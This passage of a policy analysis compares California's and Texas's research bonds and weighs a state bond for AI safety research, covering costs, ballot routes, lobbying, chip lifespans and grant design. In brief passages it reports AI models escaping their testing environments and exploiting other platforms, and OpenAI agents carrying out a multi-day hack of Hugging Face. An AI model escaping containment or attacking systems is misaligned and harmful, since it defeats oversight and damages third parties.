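These are the official estimates for California's research bonds, with the yearly payments averaged over the whole period. The last row applies the Senate committee's assumptions to the final size of the science bond.

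| Bond | Borrowed | Years of repayment | Yearly payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 71 (2004) | $3 billion | 30 | $200 million | $6 billion |
| Proposition 14 (2020) | $5.5 billion | 25 to 30 | $260 million to $310 million | $7.8 billion |
| Proposition 38 (2026) | $8.4 billion | 20 | $500 million to $600 million | $10 billion to $12 billion |
| General science bond (2028 vote) | $7.5 billion | 30 | $450 million | $13.4 billion |

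The journalist David Jensen puts the full cost of CIRM's $8.5 billion in bonds at about $12 billion. The table suggests almost $14 billion, but the 2004 estimate for Proposition 71 was too high because it assumed 30 years of payments. The state tended to repay these bonds over ten years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2019).

The first CIRM bonds carried 5.168 percent interest. At that rate, repaying $3 billion over 30 years would cost $199 million a year and $6 billion in all. Repaying it over ten years would cost $392 million a year and $3.9 billion in all. The shorter period saved about $2 billion in interest but made the yearly payments much larger. In 2019, when CIRM had almost run out of money for grants, California was paying $327 million a year on its bonds. Adding $7.8 billion for Proposition 14 to the $3.9 billion gives a total of $11.7 billion, close to Jensen's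 figure.

CIRM paid $68 million in early interest out of bond proceeds under Proposition 71. It did the same under Proposition 14 until January 2026, and the Legislative Analyst's Office expected those payments to total in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

An estimate published by the Texas Legislature assumes that the state repays CPRIT's debt differently, with equal payments of principal every year for 20 years, plus 6 percent interest on the remaining balance. For $300 million of bonds, CPRIT's limit for one year, the first payment would be $33 million and the last just under $16 million. The total would be $489 million, which is $34 million less than with level payments, because the state would reduce the debt faster at the start.

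CPRIT owed $2.13 billion in August 2025, according to the Texas Bond Review Board's *Annual Report* (2025). Texas expects to pay $235 million on this debt in fiscal 2026 and $210 million in fiscal 2030. The payments still due total $2.77 billion, of which about $640 million is interest. This excludes future borrowing. Repaying CPRIT's full $6 billion on the terms above would cost about $9.8 billion. The Legislative Budget Board expects the final bond sale in fiscal 2035, so Texans could still be making payments in the 2050s.

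These costs build up slowly. Before the 2019 renewal, McGeady and Keyton of the Legislative Budget Board predicted that the second $3 billion would cost $12 million in 2021 and $113 million by 2024. Lawmakers who put a bond on the ballot therefore leave most of the payments to later budgets.

### Appropriating the same sum each year

California could instead give researchers the $618 million a year that it would pay investors in the example. Over 20 years, researchers would receive $12.4 billion instead of $8.4 billion, an advantage of only about 10 percent after inflation. But a bond could provide the full $8.4 billion within ten years, while annual appropriations would have provided $6.2 billion by then.

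Borrowing and direct appropriation differ more in a recession. If General Fund revenue fell by a tenth and lawmakers cut all spending by the same share, the research appropriation would lose $62 million that year. If the state had sold bonds instead, it would still owe the full $618 million, so other programs would have to absorb the cut. Health care and other programs that the state funds only after paying bondholders would be the most exposed.

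Borrowing therefore protects researchers partly at the expense of people who depend on other state services. It also protects only money the state has already raised, as CIRM found during the borrowing freeze of 2008–2009.

Research financed by bonds is also harder for a state to stop paying for. When New York closed its stem cell program, it needed money only for the remaining contracts. If California closed CIRM now, it would still owe investors about $2.2 billion in principal, based on the state's debt statement for June 2026.

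### Less room for other borrowing

Research bonds take up a small share of each state's budget. California spends about 3 percent of its General Fund revenue repaying bonds, below the historical average of about 4 percent. Proposition 38 will add about a quarter of a percentage point. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2020) expected the 2020 stem cell bond to raise the state's yearly bond payments by about 4 percent.

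Texas lawmakers may not authorize more debt if the yearly payments from general revenue, including those on bonds not yet sold, would exceed 5 percent of that revenue's three-year average. In August 2025 the figure was 1.58 percent. McGeady and Keyton estimated in 2019 that CPRIT's second $3 billion would add 0.49 percentage points, so the limit leaves room for several more programs of that size.

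Texas repays so little debt from general revenue that CPRIT's bonds make up a large share of it. They account for a third of the $714 million in payments scheduled for 2026. Excluding the state's highway bonds, which Texas has repaid from its highway fund since 2017, they account for more than half. The Legislative Budget Board attributed most of a $61.6 million increase in debt service for 2026–27 to CPRIT.

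Political limits apply well before either state runs out of borrowing capacity, as the repeated cuts to Wiener's science bond showed.

### Should future taxpayers pay?

The usual case for state debt is that people who benefit from a project should help pay for it. A bridge built in 2026 will carry drivers in 2046, so it is fair for taxpayers in 2046 to pay some of the cost. By the same reasoning, a state should not borrow for everyday expenses, because later taxpayers would be paying for services they never received.

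Research partly fits both cases. A grant pays for salaries and supplies that researchers soon use up, but a discovery can help patients indefinitely. Kaplan objected to borrowing for projects that may never produce a treatment. Supporters of research bonds reply that future patients will receive most of the benefit and should share the cost.

A failed project wastes the same amount of money whether the state borrowed it or took it from this year's taxes, and research funders expect many projects to fail, so the risk of failure is not in itself a reason to avoid debt. But debt puts part of the loss on people who were too young to vote on the bond or had not yet moved to the state. They would have more reason to complain about paying for a disappointing research program in 2046 than about paying for a bridge they can use.

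The benefit to future patients is a stronger reason for the federal government to borrow for research than for a state to do so. A bridge mainly serves people in the state that built it, but a cure developed in California will help patients everywhere, and only California's taxpayers will repay the bonds.

CIRM's bonds also show that borrowing does not always push costs far into the future. By June 2026, California had paid off $2.26 billion of the $3 billion that voters authorized in 2004. The first approved treatment had arrived only three months earlier, so taxpayers had repaid most of the principal before any patient could benefit from an approved product. This partly answers the concern about burdening future generations, but it also means that patients who benefit later will pay little of the cost.

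The case for borrowing is strongest for laboratory buildings, which last for decades, as schools do. It is weaker for ordinary grants, where the main reason to borrow is to start sooner or protect the money from lawmakers. Opponents of CPRIT's renewal in Texas did not think this was reason enough. They said cancer research was not an essential function of state government, according to the House Research Organization's *HJR 12*.

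### Why research bonds are often taxable

Investors usually pay no federal income tax on interest from state bonds, so they accept a lower rate. An investor whose interest is taxed at 25 percent keeps 3.75 percent from a taxable bond paying 5 percent. A tax-exempt bond paying 4 percent would earn that investor more, and the state would save money by paying 4 percent instead of 5.

Federal rules generally reserve this exemption for public projects such as roads and bridges. They restrict its use when a state shares revenue with a private business, according to California Healthline's *Hearing Addresses Royalties From Proposition 71-Funded Research*. CIRM planned to fund companies and collect part of the income from their discoveries, so California had to consider giving up either the exemption or the royalties.

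A San Francisco Chronicle article reposted by Consumer Watchdog reported that the Treasurer's office and a lawyer at the state's bond counsel could not say for certain how the federal tax authorities would treat such an unusual program. The Chronicle also reported that Robert Klein had known before the 2004 election that the state might need taxable bonds but had not told the public, according to the California Stem Cell Report (2007).

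The Center for Genetics and Society estimated in a report that taxable bonds would cost an extra $420 million to $700 million, and the Oakland Tribune published an estimate of up to $1 billion. California did sell taxable bonds for Proposition 71, but the ten-year repayment period probably kept the extra cost well below these estimates. If the taxable rate was one percentage point higher than the tax-exempt rate, the extra interest on $3 billion was about $190 million.

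Texas's budget assumes 6.5 percent interest on taxable bonds and 5.5 percent on tax-exempt ones for 2026–27. CPRIT can issue both taxable and tax-exempt short-term notes, but a spring 2026 statement from the Texas Public Finance Authority shows $236 million outstanding, all of it in the series that the Texas Bond Review Board (2026) lists as taxable.

Proposition 38 also requires recipients to share revenue with the state, so it could face the same problem. If California had to pay 5 percent interest instead of 4 on the full $8.4 billion, the 20-year cost would rise by about $1.1 billion.

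### Have royalties repaid the bonds?

Royalties have covered almost none of the debt in either state. By late 2019, CIRM's grant recipients had paid California $352,560, about 0.1% of that year's payments on the stem cell bonds. California therefore probably paid far more in extra interest on taxable bonds, which let it keep its right to royalties, than it had received in royalties.

CPRIT has done better, collecting $10.4 million in revenue by October 2024, partly from Merck's payments for Peloton's successful drug. Those 14 years of revenue would still cover only about 16 days of CPRIT's debt service in 2026.

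Texas now reserves this income for repaying CPRIT's bonds, while CIRM's royalties no longer offset the cost to California's General Fund. Supporters of Proposition 38 promised "no net cost" in the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 38*, but CIRM's and CPRIT's royalties give the state little reason to assume this in its budget.

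## Getting AI safety research onto a state ballot

California and Texas used their bonds to expand fields that already had laboratories and patient groups. AI safety research would start with much less. No state appears to have a dedicated fund for it, and nobody appears to have filed or published a ballot measure to create one. Sponsors in California proposed several AI measures for 2026, but these were about regulating companies, not funding research.

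### What states pay for now

California's closest program is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers who cannot afford commercial AI services. Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, called for a consortium to design it. The design must promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", according to the text on Counsel Stack. But a California Legislature analysis of the bill noted that the state would establish the consortium only "upon appropriation", and the state never appropriated the money.

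CalCompute dropped out of the state budget in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). An independent group then formed the consortium with the Government Operations Agency's approval. Supporters had to ask for donations on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to pay for the report the law requires. The consortium plans to deliver it by January 1, 2027. California could probably have afforded a planning group, since the same state budget gave public colleges and universities hundreds of millions of dollars in new money (Zinshteyn, *Newsom's final budget sends more than a billion dollars*, 2026).

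New York has gone further with Empire AI, a $400 million university consortium that shares computing power. Safety researchers can benefit from such a cluster, but it supports AI research in general. Some California colleges are also setting up their own data centers (Echelman 2026, *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*).

No state appears to run a laboratory that tests advanced AI models. California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, instead requires the state to certify private testers by January 2028. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that when the testing group METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's own agents, it used about $400,000 of computing credits, all of which OpenAI supplied for free. Depending on the company under investigation is a problem even if the company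 behaves well, and public money might help investigators avoid it.

In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency recommended making CalCompute a publicly owned resource where independent researchers could test advanced models. AI developers would fund it through a surcharge on the fees they pay to outside testers, StateScoop reported. This recommendation is the closest there is to an active proposal for state-funded AI safety research, and it would need approval from lawmakers rather than voters. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but it is unclear whether he will prioritize CalCompute.

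### The AI measures proposed for 2026

Technology questions rarely reached California's ballot until recently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By December 2025, five AI initiatives were pending, according to Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*.

One of the initiatives filed for 2026 would have created a "California AI Safety Fund", but the money would have gone to a regulator. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that could certify the largest AI companies each year, delay some increases in their systems' capabilities and issue emergency orders. Companies would have funded the commission through registration fees, penalties and yearly assessments of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. California has no such commission,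 and in November Newsom was still recommending that the state acquire emergency powers over AI models.

The best-known measure was about children's use of AI chatbots. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict minors' access to chatbots that imitate human relationships. Tech companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against this and related legislation, according to Salem Interactive Media's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. A week after the veto, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed an initiative that reused much of the bill, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

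OpenAI responded in December with a rival measure based on a law that Newsom had already signed. Senator Padilla's office, which had produced that law, called the measure an attempt to freeze future safety rules. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media combined their proposals. Common Sense Media said the new version included independent safety audits, but CalMatters (2026) reported that it dropped the group's proposed bans on smartphones in schools and sexually explicit chatbots for minors.

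The sponsors later shelved the measure, and on September 10 Newsom signed several laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The threat of a ballot measure probably encouraged lawmakers to act, although parents were already pressing them to.

Supporters of AI safety research could try the same tactic, since California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative until it formally qualifies. They might get a yearly appropriation or a referred bond in exchange. An appropriation would be quicker but less secure. OpenAI's response also shows that a company can counter a measure it dislikes by writing a milder one. If two conflicting measures pass in California, the one with more votes prevails.

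### Routes to the ballot

In California, an initiative statute needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. The numbers for 2028 will depend on turnout in November 2026. If 12 million people voted for governor, a statute would need 600,000 signatures and an amendment 960,000.

| Route in California | Requirement before the vote | Next likely vote |
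|---|---|---|
| Initiative statute | 546,651 signatures in 2026 | November 2028 |
| Initiative that amends the constitution | 874,641 signatures in 2026 | November 2028 |
| Bond referred by the legislature | 54 of 80 Assembly votes, 27 of 40 Senate votes and the governor's signature | A date lawmakers choose |
| Share of the general science bond | None, because the measure is already on the ballot | March 2028 |

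Each of these needs only a simple majority of voters. A statute can authorize a bond, but constitutional protection like CIRM's requires the higher number of signatures.

Sponsors of an initiative would have to start in 2027. According to Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)*, Common Sense and OpenAI filed their combined measure on January 8, 2026, and the state suggested that most campaigns submit signatures by April 17. That left 14 weeks, and campaigns cannot collect signatures until the attorney general writes an official title and summary.

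A bond that the legislature refers to the ballot doesn't need a petition, but Wiener's general science bond passed the Senate with only one vote to spare. Its AI provisions offer the cheapest route, because safety researchers could apply for grants without running a campaign, though the law reserves no money for them.

MultiState counts 19 other states where citizens can pass laws directly, including Arizona, Colorado, Michigan, Ohio, Oregon, Utah and Washington. New York and Texas don't allow this, so supporters there would have to persuade lawmakers first. Some states with citizen initiatives restrict their use for spending. Massachusetts forbids them to appropriate money, and Nevada requires an initiative that involves spending to raise the revenue as well.

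### What a campaign would cost

Most California campaigns pay companies to collect signatures, and the price rises when several petitions compete for the same workers. At $5 to $15 per required signature, a plausible range, collecting enough signatures to put a statute on the 2026 ballot would have cost about $3 million to $8 million, and a constitutional amendment about $4 million to $13 million.

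Winning the election usually costs more than getting on the ballot. CIRM's renewal campaign raised about $15 million and Michelson's at least $58.2 million, with almost no opposition. A measure that threatened large companies could be far more expensive. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million to pass Proposition 22, which let them keep treating drivers as contractors.

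The funding source for AI safety research would affect who opposes it. A 2026 proposal for a one-time tax on California's billionaires drew opposition from Silicon Valley leaders and an expensive campaign against it before it qualified for the ballot, according to *California billionaire tax proposal has enough support* (Austin, 2026). A bond repaid from general taxes would give AI companies much less reason to object.

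### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives have already spent heavily on candidates. Donors to Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors who wanted less regulation. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

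Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in one New York City race. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) puts Leading the Future's share of the $21.3 million at $8.2 million, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million. Bores lost to a candidate who has since endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies, so neither side got good value for its money.

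*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the midterms, including $170 million from crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI. That $80 million seems to include groups on both sides, because Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the general election lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Republicans lost many races that year, so AI may not have been the reason.

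The industry did better in Sacramento. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and other tech interests supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to outside groups in California's legislative races. *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that tech companies and investors spent at least $50 million and helped elect nine business-friendly Democrats. This influence matters most for a bond referred by the legislature, which as few as 14 of the 40 senators could block. An initiative would bypass the legislature, but the companies could spend the same money on advertising to voters.

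AI companies would not necessarily oppose research funding. Their political spending has mainly been about regulation, and a grant program imposes no rules on them. Some might even welcome public money for work they would otherwise have to pay for. The companies would have more reason to object if the measure also required them to give researchers access to their models.

### What voters want

Hashim and Irwin write that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation. The elections offer some support for this, since Leading the Future mostly avoided close races in the fall. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Campaign observers told him the groups knew how unpopular AI had become.

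Voters who want AI regulated may not want to pay for research, though. No independent pollster appears to have asked Californians in 2026 whether they would support borrowing for AI safety research. Common Sense cited its own polling of California voters for the children's measure, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, but a sponsor's poll on chatbots is weak evidence of support for a research bond. Voters who distrust AI companies might reasonably prefer to make those companies pay for the research.

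Some of the public anger is also about data centers. If a measure paid for a public computing cluster, voters angry about data centers would be deciding whether to fund another one.

### Patients, parents and donors

The medical campaigns could explain in a sentence whom the money would help. Patients and their families campaigned for the stem cell bonds, and Lance Armstrong campaigned for CPRIT. National patient groups also brought members, staff and names that voters trusted, and AI safety research has no comparable organization.

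Parents have come closest to filling that role. Maria Raine held a photograph of her son Adam at a September event for California's new children's laws. Adam died by suicide after a chatbot "coached" him, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Her story is a strong argument for rules on chatbots, but it is harder to connect to a five-year grant for better ways of monitoring AI agents, and a campaign that tried could seem exploitative.

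Supporters could point to wider dangers instead. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other platforms. These incidents may worry more people than a rare disease does, but few voters know anyone harmed by them. Universities and research unions, which campaigned for Wiener's science bond, are more likely allies than patient groups.

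The campaign would also need a rich sponsor like Klein or Gary Michelson. Many of the obvious candidates made their money in AI. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so its founders and employees could easily afford a petition. Voters might fairly ask why people with shares in an AI company were writing the rules for research on its products. Michelson's measure passed despite a similar objection, but nobody spent much money publicizing that objection.

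### Could Congress override a state research fund?

Attempts to override state AI laws have so far targeted regulation. A ban on state AI rules would probably not affect grants to universities, because the grants don't require AI companies to do anything. Federal politics have also shifted. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe, would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

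A ballot measure might combine research grants with duties for companies, such as opening their models to state-funded researchers. A federal law could cancel those duties even if it left the grants in place, so drafters would be wise to design the research program to work without the duties.

The federal government could also use other funding to pressure a state. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order was aimed at regulation, so a research bond alone would be an unlikely target. Cuts to federal grants are a greater risk for California's universities, and the administration has already made such cuts for other reasons.

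## Would a bond suit AI safety research?

No public body appears to have estimated what a state bond for AI safety research would cost. The best guide is the Legislative Analyst's Office's estimate that repaying Proposition 38's $8.4 billion would cost $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years. At the same ratio, a $1 billion bond would cost California about $60 million to $71 million a year, or $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion in total. After inflation, that total is about 10 percent more than paying cash.

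California could afford the payments. They would take less than 0.03 percent of General Fund spending, which is $251.5 billion for 2026–27, according to Sisney (2026) in *FYI*. It is harder to say what the money would add and whether it would arrive in time.

### What $1 billion would add

If the state spent the money evenly over ten years, the $100 million a year would exceed the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. The British science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give the institute £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year until 2029–30. In a job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), the institute describes itself as the "largest and best-funded team" of its kind in the world.

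Private donors spend far more. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The other charitable figures below are estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

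| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | £60 million |
| A $1 billion California bond | – | $100 million a year, once running |

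The 13 charitable funders in Manifund's main table expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though that total includes some money twice because they also fund one another. A California bond would add about 5 percent.

AI safety research may lack people more than money. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and its own grantmaking is limited mainly by staff time. A new state fund could therefore compete for the same researchers and grant officers. It would add more by training people, which takes years and suits a ten-year fund. Private support for training can be unreliable. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the program.

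### Paying for researchers and chips

If each researcher cost $400,000 a year, including computing and university overhead, $100 million would support 250 researchers. The $400,000 figure is an assumption, and pay in the field varies widely. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at £85,000 to £95,000, more than half of it an allowance for technical skills. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a grantmaking organization, offers engineers $250,000 to $350,000. At least one leading AI company has advertised research jobs at $350,000 to $500,000 plus shares. California could not match that company's pay for many people, so it would depend on researchers who valued independence or university life.

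Chips are a worse match for long-term debt. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some equipment from six years to five because AI was advancing quickly. It also recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it was retiring early. Meta, however, lengthened its estimate to five and a half years in the same reporting season.

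Critics think these estimates are too long. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the realistic life at one to three years. But Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) points out that Google rented out one type of chip until nine years after its launch. Investment analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) also noted that better software had made a five-year-old Nvidia chip two to three times as fast as it was at first.

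Both sides can be right, because a chip that still works may be a poor buy if a new one does the same job for much less. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) calls this economic obsolescence. Safety researchers could probably use old chips for experiments on small models, but they would need newer ones to study the most advanced systems.

The next table gives the share of a loan that California would still owe when the chips it bought with the money were no longer useful. It assumes a 20-year loan at 4 percent interest, repaid in equal yearly payments.

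| Useful life | Basis | Share still owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years | Princeton CITP's estimate | 90 to 97 percent |
| 5 to 6 years | Company accounts, according to Cooper | 78 to 82 percent |
| 7 to 9 years | Physical life, according to Zeoli | 64 to 73 percent |

Even on the most generous estimate, taxpayers would owe nearly two-thirds of the price of chips that nobody was using. The state could repay the loan in five years instead, but that would cost about $225 million a year, more than twice the fund's yearly spending, so it would be simpler to pay cash.

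California's ordinary bond law makes it easier to buy computer chips than to pay researchers. *Government Code section 16727*, as published by Public.Law, generally limits bond money to buildings and other physical property that lasts at least ten to 15 years, but it also allows equipment that lasts two years or more. It does not list research salaries, and it allows state grants only for the same kinds of property. Proposition 38 exempts its own bonds from these restrictions, and an AI safety measure would have to do the same.

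The fund could give researchers grants to rent computing time instead of buying chips itself. At Rajgopal's example price of $40,000 a chip, a full year's budget would buy 2,500 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Meta used 16,384 chips to train its Llama 3 model. Renting would let each year's grants pay for current hardware, and researchers could stop renting when a project ended.

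Renting computing time is the better choice, because a fund this small should not have to guess which chips its researchers will need in five years. But the state would still be repaying the loan long after researchers had used up the computing time, and much of the money would go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI themselves.

### From the vote to the first grant

The medical programs were slow to start, even without counting the time their backers spent getting on the ballot.

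| Program | Vote | First grant money | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | November 2004 | Spring 2006, from philanthropists' loans | About 17 months |
| CPRIT | November 2007 | 2010 | At least 25 months |
| DPRIT | November 2025 | None by December 2026 | 13 months so far |
| Proposition 38's institute | November 2026 | Possible from about March 2027 | About 4 months |

An initiative for AI safety research would probably go to voters in November 2028. If it met the same delays as CIRM and CPRIT, its first grants would be paid between the spring and the end of 2030. If the state then sold bonds for ten years and repaid each bond over 20 years, it would make the last payments around 2060.

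AI is changing much faster than that. OpenAI agents recently carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold since 2024. The head of its AI grantmaking thinks AI that could transform society may arrive within the next few years, and cites rapid progress in capabilities and the rise of AI agents that write software. If it does, a bond approved in 2028 could miss the years when safety research matters most. But this timeline is uncertain, and Coefficient Giving considers most of its work worthwhile even if progress is slower.

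Drafters could shorten the delay by copying Proposition 38's start-up loan of up to $100 million. That sum would cover a year of AI safety grants, so a lawsuit that deterred bond investors would not stop the program immediately. Taxpayers would bear the loss if a court struck down the bonds.

Proposition 38 can also move quickly because it practically chooses its institute in advance. A fair competition takes longer, even for private funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May and had announced no winners by November 1. If a state agency needed three months to appoint a board and five or six to run its first round, it could start paying grants in the late summer or fall of 2029, which would be a good result for a public program.

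It would still be slower than Coefficient Giving, which approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The charity typically requires approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated the grant. CPRIT's unreviewed $11 million award to Peloton showed why a state agency should not handle $10 million that way.

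A state fund could use a faster process for small grants, however. BlueDot Impact, a training charity, decides on grants of up to $20,000 in an average of five days. A state fund might let two staff members approve grants of up to $50,000, publish every award and spend no more than 5 percent of its yearly budget this way. Mistakes would cost little and be easy to spot. Larger grants would still go through peer review.

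### Defining AI safety for ten years

A ballot measure has to describe its subject in words that will still apply many years later. Proposition 71 did this fairly well. It defined stem cells by what they can do, so when, a few years later, scientists learned to make such cells from ordinary adult cells, CIRM could fund that research too. The measure also let CIRM support other promising medical research if two-thirds of its reviewers agreed.

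Proposition 38 is looser. Its research chapter defines ten terms, including "software" and "know-how", but not immunology. It lists nine kinds of research that the money may support and explicitly allows others. Leaving immunology undefined should cause few problems, because it is an established science and most experts agree roughly on what it covers.

AI safety is harder to define. Schmidt Sciences now calls its program "Science of Trustworthy AI", and Britain dropped "Safety" from its institute's name in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation includes defenses against biological threats in its work on AI resilience. Macroscopic, a Swiss charity, includes the welfare of AI systems. If a measure didn't define the term, its board could fund almost anything involving AI.

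Following the stem cell example, drafters could define the subject by its purpose, such as research mainly intended to understand, measure or prevent serious harm to people from AI systems. This wording does not mention chatbots or any other current technology. Here is how it might apply to four proposals:

| Proposal | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|
| Examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception | Yes |
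| Detecting engineered viruses | Only if AI's role in creating them is the main subject |
| Studying whether AI systems can suffer | No, because the harm is not to people |
| Making a commercial coding assistant more reliable | Unclear |

The last proposal is the most worrying, because a company could describe almost any improvement to its product as safety research. It would help to also require that recipients publish their methods and that reviewers judge companies unlikely to pay for the work themselves. Reviewers would sometimes get this wrong, but these conditions would exclude ordinary product development.

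The measure could also require an outside panel to review the list of eligible topics every two years. The board would then accept the panel's changes or explain publicly why it disagreed. California reviews its agreement with the immunology institute every five years, which would be too long an interval for AI.

Review cannot fix a badly written definition, so lawmakers need some power to amend it. Proposition 38's rules would prevent this, because they bar lawmakers from ever changing what the bond money is for. A better rule for AI would let two-thirds of each house change the definition after two years, if the change furthered the measure's purpose. A shorter wait than Proposition 71's three years makes sense because AI moves faster than stem cell research.

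This power would carry a risk, since technology companies spend heavily on legislative elections and might persuade lawmakers to add product development to the definition. Drafters could require the outside panel to recommend any change first, though a court might have to decide whether that condition was valid.

### Experts with ties to AI companies

Many of the people best qualified to judge AI safety proposals work for AI companies, own shares in them or need their cooperation to study unreleased models. The companies also fund some independent research. Manifund reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business help finance the Alignment Project, a British research fund of more than £27 million. Leading developers and charities created an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum,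 which is the developers' industry group, has managed that fund directly since 2025.

The field is so small that charities face similar problems. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began asking nine outside organizations for nonbinding advice on disputed grants. One of them, the research group FAR.AI, lists the fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). This illustrates how hard it is to find knowledgeable people with no stake in the outcome, though it is not evidence of favoritism.

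Recusal alone would be a weak safeguard. Under rules like Proposition 38's, a board member employed by an AI company would only have to abstain from votes on grants to that company. The member could still vote on research priorities, including whether to fund testing of the company's models.

A stronger design would separate the board from the reviewers. Board members could not work for, advise or own shares in an AI developer, or work for an institution likely to apply for funding. The rule would have to exempt ordinary pension and index funds, because many of them hold shares in large technology companies. Experts with company ties could still review proposals, but would disclose those ties publicly and stay out of any decision that affected the company or its direct competitors.

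Such a board would know less about AI, but it would not need to score proposals. California could appoint retired scientists, auditors, and safety specialists from aviation or medicine. Some charities already have strict rules about financial ties to AI companies. Astralis, a foundation that planned to raise about $100 million for the field in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By default, Coefficient Giving donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity so that it does not profit from the policies it supports.

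CPRIT's grant scandal suggests that such a board is not enough on its own. An AI safety fund would also need a rule like the one CPRIT came under after the scandal, which requires a sworn account of each project's review.

Researchers would still depend on companies for access under these rules, and a company could refuse to work with critics even if they had a grant. The fund could at least forbid agreements that let a company block publication. Proposition 38 requires researchers to show their own institution any paper 30 days before publication, and the institution may ask for a delay to protect a patent. For AI safety, a better reason for a short delay would be to let a company fix a dangerous security flaw.

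### Yearly budgets, cash and private money

A legislature could pay for the same research without borrowing. Britain planned its institute's budget several years ahead through the ordinary spending process. It also funded a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT can move money between years and away from programs that perform poorly, which is useful in a field that changes quickly.

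The British plan has weaknesses too. The institute's budget falls from £66 million to £60 million and then stays flat for four years, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. DSIT also describes the figures as a guide, which gives researchers less certainty than money already in a dedicated fund.

A program costing $100 million a year would be about 0.04 percent of California's General Fund spending. The California Budget & Policy Center reported in 2026 that state officials expected continuing deficits, but a program this small would barely affect those deficits. Lawmakers' lack of interest is a more serious obstacle, since they have not even funded the planning group for CalCompute.

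If they did become interested, setting aside cash would be better than borrowing in the first few years. A reserve of $200 million would cover two years of grants, avoid interest and let the agency start without waiting for investors. Lawmakers could then decide whether the program deserved more money. They could also take the reserve back in a bad year, as opponents of the Texas dementia fund have tried to do, unless voters had protected it.

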